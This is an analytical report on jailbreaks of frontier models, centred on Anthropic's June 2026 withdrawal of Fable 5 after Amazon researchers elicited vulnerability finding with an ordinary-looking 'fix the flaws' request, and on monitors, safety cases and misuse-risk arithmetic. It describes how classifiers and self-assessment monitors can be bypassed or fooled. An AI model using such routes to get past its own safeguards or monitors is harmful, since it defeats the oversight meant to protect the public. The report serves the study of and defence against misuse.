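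Software patches can also leave the cause of a flaw in place. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a flaw disclosed in 2023 in Apache InLong, a data-processing program. Another part of the program had the same fault, which developers did not patch until June 2026. Engineers could correct the responsible code once they understood the fault, but developers have no comparable way to find every prompt that exploits the same weakness in a language model.

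This helps to explain why Google and its critics disagree about disclosure programmes. Google has said they are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on blocking a known class, but Google's point is stronger for the underlying weakness. A developer can block a known class without waiting to fix the underlying weakness, so the difficulty of the long-term fix is a poor reason not to accept reports.

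Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Anthropic gives the example of one that exploits a fundamental capability of the model. The developer could meanwhile block a wider range of requests or restrict who may use the model, but it can't do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

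## When has a jailbreak stopped a release?

If a developer can't fix a jailbreak quickly, it can withdraw the model until the jailbreak is fixed. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch, because a US government order left it little choice. The model was unavailable for almost three weeks. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had held back newer models on its own initiative because its classifiers weren't good enough.

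### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day, it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered the first Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, but was selling a version to everyone less than three months later.

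Anthropic answered that the safeguards had improved. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called the safeguards substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. It had also made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

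Anthropic relied on monitoring and its new 30-day data retention to catch people who got past its safeguards, which it did not promise would stop everyone. Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts".

### Amazon's finding and the export-control order

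Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud service, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws.

Programmers make such requests every day, which may be why the launch tests didn't reveal the problem. The launch test with 30 public jailbreaks checked whether disguising an openly harmful request would get it past the safeguards, but Amazon's request needed little disguise. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a classifier has to predict what the user will do with the answer.

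The government had learned of Amazon's report by Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order under export controls, which are legal limits on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

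On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

### The government's side

Anthropic says the government's letter did not explain its national security concern in detail, so outsiders have had to infer the reasoning. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, attributes the order to concern about the models' hacking abilities and reports that Amazon's discovery prompted it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a hostile government or criminal group that got past them might gain most of Mythos 5's abilities.

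Amazon's results also didn't show how broadly its method worked, and by 12 June nobody had published a measurement of that. The researchers had obtained a few minor vulnerabilities, but an attacker might have used the same method on more important software. Suspending the model while experts investigated would cost Anthropic some sales, whereas leaving it on sale might have allowed serious attacks. On that reasoning, a short suspension was defensible even if the jailbreak would probably turn out to be minor.

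An export control was an odd way to address a jailbreak, however. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom the order did not cover, and a foreign intelligence service can use stolen API keys or accounts opened in other people's names. The order closed these gaps only because Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered and had to shut everyone out. It also covered Mythos 5, although that model's users already had fewer safeguards to get past. Amazon's jailbreak can't fully explain why Mythos 5 was included, so the government was probably also worried about foreign access to the underlying model.

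### Anthropic's side

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had given Amazon nothing it couldn't get from other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested also reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. A jailbreak like that would get the lowest rating on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted.

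This is strong evidence about the answers Amazon received, but weaker evidence about the method. If the flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them whether or not the method could also get Fable 5 to do its best work. A more informative test would apply the method to flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find and see whether Fable 5 finds them. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic reported that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Its account doesn't describe such a test, so readers have to take the claim about breadth largely on trust.

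Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The argument is sound if the standard is that any jailbreak justifies a recall, since AISI's record suggests that every model on sale can be jailbroken.

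But the government may have used a narrower standard, such as any bypass of a model with exceptional hacking abilities. It left GPT-5.5 on sale, although Anthropic said publicly that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI complied, but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". Both interventions concerned a company's newest and most capable models.

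The general halt Anthropic warned of did not happen. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September. Developers can therefore release models under some version of the government's standard, though nobody outside the government knows exactly what that standard was in June.

The complaint about procedure is harder to answer, because a developer can fix a fault much faster if it knows what the fault is. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. In June, it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak and had to work out for itself which report had led to the order.

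### What the repair achieved

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still provide information, but too little to help an attacker.

The 99% is an average over repeated uses of one known technique. It is narrower than a refusal rate on a general test set, because the developer trained the classifier to stop the same technique it was tested on. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop a different technique, or how long an attacker would need to find one. Even with the original technique, a block rate of exactly 99% would give an attacker an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent attempts, though by Anthropic's account, what got through would be of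 little use.

A reworded version of the technique would test the repair better, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for one. If Amazon's technique always worked before the repair, and the new classifier generalises about as well as the one Peng and colleagues retrained, a reworded version would succeed about 6% of the time. An attacker would then have an even chance of success after 11 attempts instead of 69. Anthropic's classifier may do better, because Anthropic had more time and more information about the attack than Peng and colleagues allowed their defence.

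The new classifier also wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which many customers use the model for. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Opus 4.8 answers those requests, the new classifier keeps very little from someone who repeats exactly what Amazon did. Its security value lies in harder tasks that Fable 5 could have done but Opus 4.8 can't.

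### Independent assessments

Most outside evidence about the safeguards is favourable to Anthropic, but Anthropic itself reported much of it. The company says that government researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government experts praised the safeguards that the government had just found inadequate. Both judgements can be right, because a system can resist nearly every attack and still have one gap that matters. FAR.AI's later test found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which supports CAISI's view but doesn't rule out such a gap.

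The government's public statements are less technical. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Lutnick reportedly records Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and notify it of malicious activity. Forrester's warning to businesses about government visibility therefore had some basis. The promises also make it impossible to tell how much the new classifier contributed to the government's decision to lift the controls.

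Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, later responded to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the government should have the power to block releases but should avoid arbitrary and secretive judgements. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle them. He expects "many huge problems" with government control, but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products. If he is right, a clearer legal process would have made the June order easier to challenge and explain, but officials and Anthropic could still have disagreed about what Amazon's finding meant.

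### The pause of November 2026

Amodei made that proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. He argued that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He then disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

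The essay also announced other delays, and some news reports confused them. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that this was mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. The separate pause in releases has no fixed length because it depends on the classifiers. CyberScoop described the six-week delay as a delay to a release, as did the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, although her article correctly describes a delay in training.

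In his sentence about the classifiers, Amodei doesn't name a model, give a test result, or say what kind of shortfall Anthropic found. Since a stricter threshold almost always reduces misses, he most likely meant that the company could not reach an acceptable rate of misses without blocking more legitimate work than customers would tolerate. Fable 5 had already drawn complaints about excessive blocking, and Anthropic had loosened its biology safeguards in August.

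A classifier that meets the standard for one model can also fall below it for the next, even if it performs just as well. If a successful attack with the next model would do ten times as much damage, the safeguards have to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected damage the same. As Gleave argued, a more capable model may also need fewer queries to help an attacker.

The company has since assigned more people to the problem. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It had also added people before launching Fable 5, when it doubled the safeguards staff and judged the result good enough within a month.

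### Reactions to the essay

Anthropic's shares, which had been listed only 11 days earlier, rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Many things affect a single day's share price, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors expected the pause to be very expensive.

AI safety researchers were less impressed, though they mostly discussed other parts of the essay. Lifland's group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It also disagreed with Amodei about how to slow AI development. Amodei proposed blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The pause in releases is a voluntary version of this rule. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing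 power that companies may use for AI research, which would not require anyone to judge whether particular safeguards are good enough.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, conceded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. But he called the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. He also warned against taking the company's sacrifices at face value. In his view, it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see. After June, Anthropic had an obvious reason to avoid launching a model that the government might shut down within days. A pause for that reason would still protect the public, but it would be weaker evidence of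 what the company would do without such pressure.

### What the two decisions rested on

| | The June order | The November pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The US government | Anthropic |
| Models affected | Two that were already in use | New models before general release |
| Known evidence | One outside report of a bypass | An internal finding that the classifiers fell short |
| What ended it, or would end it | A new classifier, government testing and promises by Anthropic | Better misuse classifiers |

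Anthropic opposed the first decision and made the second. These positions can be reconciled because a single jailbreak is weak evidence about a whole system. Amazon's report showed that one route existed, and Anthropic had predicted such routes before the launch. A finding that the classifiers as a group miss too much would be a better reason to stop, since it would apply to attacks that nobody has tried yet. Holding back a new model also disrupts fewer people than withdrawing one that people already depend on.

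The evidence for the better reason is harder to check, though. Several companies and government bodies examined Amazon's report, and Anthropic published the results of its own comparison with weaker models. The only public evidence about the November pause is one sentence from Anthropic's chief executive. If Anthropic resumes releases next year, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it has improved the classifiers or lowered the standard unless it publishes the standard and the results.

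### Could monitoring and repair have been enough?

In June, Anthropic argued that they could cover what the classifiers missed. The government did not accept this while a known bypass still worked, but it let the model return after Anthropic had blocked the technique, without requiring proof that no other bypasses existed. The government seems to have considered fast repair acceptable as long as the public couldn't use the model in the meantime.

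By November, Anthropic had a stronger monitor than the ones in Greenblatt's plan. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which Claude judges each conversation right after it responds. Claude records whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Greenblatt had assumed a catch rate of only 5% per query, though with a false positive rate ten times lower.

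The method is particularly attractive for future models because the model that held the conversation also assesses it, so the assessments improve as the models do. A small separate classifier may fall behind the model it guards. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. That result is evidence for the new monitor's value, but it also means that the earlier layers had missed this misuse.

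Such a monitor still can't replace a good classifier. It runs after the answer, so it can lead to a ban but can't prevent the first harmful reply. The 94% figure covers only conversations that another AI system identified as harmful, so it leaves out any attack that fooled both systems. A jailbreak that convinces Claude a request is legitimate might also convince it to report the conversation as harmless.

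Anthropic had this monitor, the retained data and a process for rapid repair, but it still held back its new models because of weaknesses in its classifiers. For a separate reason, it also strengthened its monitoring and controls while limiting its own employees' use of a frontier model. The company appears to treat monitoring as an addition to good classifiers rather than a substitute, at least for models more capable than those it already sells. It kept selling the existing Fable models, so it apparently considers imperfect classifiers acceptable for those models when combined with monitoring and repair.

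## How can all this be put into one estimate of risk?

Imperfect classifiers backed by monitoring and repair are good enough if the harm that gets past all three is acceptably low. A developer can argue that it is in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition for AI from a British Ministry of Defence standard.

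In the simplest safety case, a developer argues that its model isn't capable of giving serious help. Anthropic can't argue this for Fable 5 because it has said that the model could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. A developer in that position has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low. To do that, it has to connect the results of jailbreak tests to real-world harm.

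### From testers' hours to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), a team that included staff of AISI and Redwood Research, make this connection for a hypothetical developer. The developer wants to show that its assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm each year. It assumes the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who works on an attack for more than two weeks.

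Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a project would need. Testers then try to get answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. These curves distinguish a jailbreak that took ten minutes from one that took ten weeks, whereas an attack success rate would count both as the same kind of success.

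Account bans would lock testers out for much of the test, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods, such as buying stolen identities, which the testers can't use.

The next step is to estimate what the delay does to an attacker. Let p_pre(t) be the chance of success after t days with an unprotected model, Q the number of requests a day that the attacker can make use of, and E(r) the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. The chance of success with the protected model, p_post, then satisfies

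p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes E(r) longer. Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and can use three a day, so that the project takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 90. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 90, the safeguards stop three quarters of those who would otherwise have got that far. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

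To get the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different attackers persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from a successful one. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the assistant's contribution.

The result is an average over attackers, weighted by the harm they would do, whereas a refusal rate is an average over prompts.

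Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. This fits the delay from searching for a jailbreak or getting a replacement account, but not an arrest, which ends the project. Another is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. The method therefore doesn't work for attacks that need only a few answers or finish within days, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem.

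### Keeping the estimate current

In the example, testers keep attacking the model after release, and they search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a real attacker would. The developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. If the developer forecasts that the risk will pass the threshold, it has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still had to finish their projects.

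However, the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month starts only when it notices the jailbreak. The developer therefore has to discover the jailbreak in less than two months, which it can't count on if the jailbreak is private. But a private jailbreak would do less damage than in the simulation, where every attacker gets it at once.

### AISI's principles

The example builds on AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, which recommends five steps:

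1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Collect evidence from attacks by people, automated attacks and fixed tests, with outsiders either gathering the evidence or reviewing it.
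4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can make old results obsolete.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, show the reasoning to outside reviewers, and publish a version with sensitive details removed.

A launch announcement that gives only a refusal rate covers part of the third step. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to fill that gap, by setting a risk threshold and working back to what the safeguards must achieve.

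AISI said in 2025 that it expected to update the principles, but its list of safeguards research up to 23 November 2026 contains no revised edition. The nearest thing to a revision is a broader project described in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), where AISI says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. AISI plans to develop new practices with the industry. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to make them mandatory.

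The British government has not set the threshold either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The gaps include having no definition of acceptable risk, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, and no requirement for safety evidence before release. A developer that writes a misuse safety case in Britain today can therefore decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

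### A worked example

A simpler model than Clymer and colleagues' is enough to show which inputs matter most. The expected added harm per year is

N × h × u × D

where N is the number of attackers per year, h is the chance that each gets enough help before the developer stops them, u is the added chance that an attack succeeds with that help, and D is the harm done by a successful attack. Suppose that every attacker already has a working jailbreak, needs k answers, and faces a chance d of detection with each one. If detections are independent and detection always stops the attacker, then h = (1 − d)^k.

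Every input in the table below is invented for illustration. Both scenarios use the same detection rate so that the effect of the other inputs is easier to see.

| Invented input | Biological attack | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year (N) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Answers each attacker needs (k) | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of detection per answer (d) | 5% | 5% |
| Resulting chance of getting enough help (h) | 0.6% | 60% |
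| Added chance of success (u) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Harm per successful attack (D) | 100,000 deaths | $100,000 |
| **Expected added harm per year** | **59 deaths** | **$30 million** |

The cybercrime figure represents about 300 extra successful attacks a year, with little variation between years. The biological figure represents a chance of about one in 1,700 each year that an extra attack kills 100,000 people. In almost every year nobody would die, so a record without deaths would be little evidence for or against the estimate.

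The next table makes one input worse at a time and shows the new result.

| Change | Biological attack | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attackers | 118 deaths | $60 million |
| Twice the added chance of success | 118 deaths | $60 million |
| Twice the harm per attack | 118 deaths | $60 million |
| Half the chance of detection per answer | 795 deaths | $39 million |
| Half as many answers needed | 769 deaths | $39 million |
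| 5% of attackers can evade the monitors every time | 556 deaths | $31 million |

In the biological scenario, halving the detection rate or the number of answers the attacker needs multiplies the expected harm by about 13, while doubling any of the first three inputs only doubles it. The attacker has to escape detection 100 times in a row, so a small change in the chance of detection per answer has a large effect on the chance of escaping every time. Greenblatt's plan is therefore also vulnerable to AI agents that do more per instruction, because an attacker using them would need fewer answers.

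In the cybercrime scenario, most attackers get what they need despite the monitors, so halving the detection rate adds only 30% to the damage. The number of attackers, the added chance of success and the harm per attack all matter more. A developer probably knows least about the added chance of success, because it depends on what criminals can already do with other tools.

The last row of the table changes the advice for the biological scenario. If all attackers face the same 5% chance of detection, doubling it to 10% cuts expected deaths from 59 to less than one. But if one attacker in 20 has a method that always evades the monitors, doubling the detection rate for the others cuts expected deaths only from 556 to 500. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the few attackers the monitors never catch, so the developer gains more from looking for the methods they use than from raising its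 average detection rate.

The refusal rate isn't in the risk model, because the risk model assumes that every attacker has a jailbreak. If only one attacker in ten could find one, both results would fall by 90%. A developer could estimate the share of attackers who would succeed from how long its testers took to find a jailbreak and how long attackers are likely to persist, but not from the refusal rate on test prompts.

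The totals are not very reliable. If N, h, u and D could each be three times too high or too low, the biological result could be anywhere from less than one death a year to about 4,800. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but the range would still be wide. Clymer and colleagues likewise call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is better than having no model. Such a model is more reliable for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a product is safe.

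The estimate also counts only harm. A full decision would include how the model helps defenders, and could include protections that don't depend on the developer. For example, better outbreak detection would lower D, and stricter screening of DNA orders would lower the chance that an attack succeeds.

### The weakest model and the added risk

The added chance of success depends on what else the attacker could use. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that refused attackers try other models, so the security of the whole system depends on the weakest leading models they can reach. Anthropic drew a more reassuring conclusion in June, arguing that Amazon's jailbreak added little because other models could find the same flaws.

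Both arguments start from the fact that attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with help from either of two jailbroken models, A and B. The developer of A can correctly say that its model adds no risk, since attackers could use B. FAR.AI is measuring the effect of all models together, so it can also correctly say that attackers have a 5% chance because at least one of the models is easy to break.

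The problem is that the developer of B can make the same argument. Each developer then finds an added risk of zero, even though the two models together have raised the attacker's chance from 1% to 5%. If both rely on the comparison, neither has a reason to improve its safeguards. If only one improves them, attackers move to the other model, so the chance stays at 5% and falls to 1% only when both improve.

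A common requirement avoids this problem because it applies to every developer at once. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its Minimal Standard for Safeguards when they buy AI systems. That would put pressure only on developers that want government customers.

The added-risk argument is also weakest for the most capable models. If model A were better than B and gave attackers an 8% chance, breaking it would add three percentage points even with B freely available. If a developer tells customers that its model does things no other model can, it can't also assume that jailbreaking the model adds no risk.

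Comparing a model with the alternatives is still reasonable, and government guidance has encouraged it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, drafted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and ExecutiveGov reported that the draft clarified the importance of this comparison, which it calls marginal risk. But as with Anthropic's severity scale, the choice of baseline can determine the result. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk "if no AI assistant is deployed", which could mean none from this developer or none from anyone. Reporting the added risk against both baselines would solve most of the problem. In the example with two equal models, each developer would report zero added risk compared with its rival and four percentage points compared with no AI, and readers could see that the zero depended on the rival's weak safeguards.

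### Open-weight models

The attacker's alternative may be a model that nobody can monitor. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report, describes five practices that developers use: filtering dangerous material out of training data, training the finished model to behave safely, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer runs the model, so they can't cover downloaded copies. The developer also can't force those copies to be fixed.

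A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone with the parameters can often remove it, and they may not need to. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied when asked again a few times.

Filtering the training data is more promising, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models and selectively removed the dangerous abilities. But the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone who has downloaded the model can do.

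In the worked example, a model without monitoring has a detection rate of zero, so every attacker gets enough help. If that model raised each attacker's chance of success as much as the closed model does, expected harm would rise from 59 deaths to 10,000 in the biological scenario and from $30 million to $50 million in the cybercrime scenario. Monitoring therefore prevents over 99% of the expected harm in the first scenario and 40% in the second. An open-weight model of equal ability would undo much more of the protection a closed developer's monitoring provides in biology than in cybercrime.

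How soon an equally capable model appears is therefore an important input to the estimate. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5, so attackers who wait for the open model may also be able to afford more attempts.

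AISI warned that the gap could widen again, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances. A test later in July gave some support to this warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which its developer planned to release with open weights, performed significantly below the most recent leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. None of these tests measured biological abilities, where the gap may be different.

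If the gap in hacking ability stays at several months, safeguards on a closed model mainly delay the spread of its abilities. The delay is useful because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. AISI calls this preparation time, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window". In the worked example, defenders who use the time well lower both the added chance of success and the harm per attack.

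The added-risk calculation becomes misleading once the open model is released. Attackers can now get the same help from it, so the added risk of the closed model falls towards zero. But the total risk has gone up, because the attackers who switch no longer face any monitoring.

### What a launch announcement would have to report

A reader who wanted to estimate the risk of a new model would need the developer to disclose:

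- **The threat.** Which attackers and harms the safeguards are meant to stop, and how much added risk the developer considers acceptable.
- **The help available without safeguards.** How much the unprotected model improves an attacker's chance of success, compared both with having no AI and with the best model already available, including open-weight ones.
- **The effort needed to break it.** How many hours testers spent, how skilled they were, what they knew about the safeguards, and how many useful answers they had obtained at each stage. The developer should also say whether it tested the version it is releasing.
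- **Detection of whole attacks.** What share of simulated attackers the monitors caught before the attackers had enough help, what share they never caught, and how many harmless users they flagged.
- **The cost of a ban.** How long testers needed to get a new account, and whether identity checks apply to everyone or only to suspicious users.
- **Repair.** How long the developer has taken to discover and fix earlier jailbreaks, and what would make it restrict or withdraw the model.
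- **Exceptions.** Which customers can use the model without classifiers or stored records, since an attacker who takes over one of their accounts faces fewer obstacles.

Anthropic said only that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, but the exact number changes the estimate. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours would give 95% confidence that similar testers would find no more than one per 1,000 hours on average. Finding none in 9,000 hours would lower that limit to one per 3,000 hours.

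The detection figures need an explanation of how the developer chose the simulated attacks. An AISI case study published in November 2026 shows that this choice can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that catches every careless attacker may still miss the one in 20 attackers who accounted for most of the risk in the biological example.

Some of this information could help attackers. If they knew that the detection rate was low for one kind of weapon, they would know where to try, much as they would have if BioTIER had named its worst theme. Developers could give such details to independent reviewers and publish the reviewers' conclusions, as AISI's fifth step allows. Total hours of testing, typical repair times and the definition of a universal jailbreak would help attackers much less, so developers have little reason to keep them secret.

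Developers should also publish the separate inputs with any overall estimate. They have the best evidence about how often attackers get past their safeguards, but they know no more than governments or outside experts about how many people want to cause a pandemic or how many would die in one. A reader who thinks the developer assumed too few attackers could then substitute a different number and keep the rest of the calculation.
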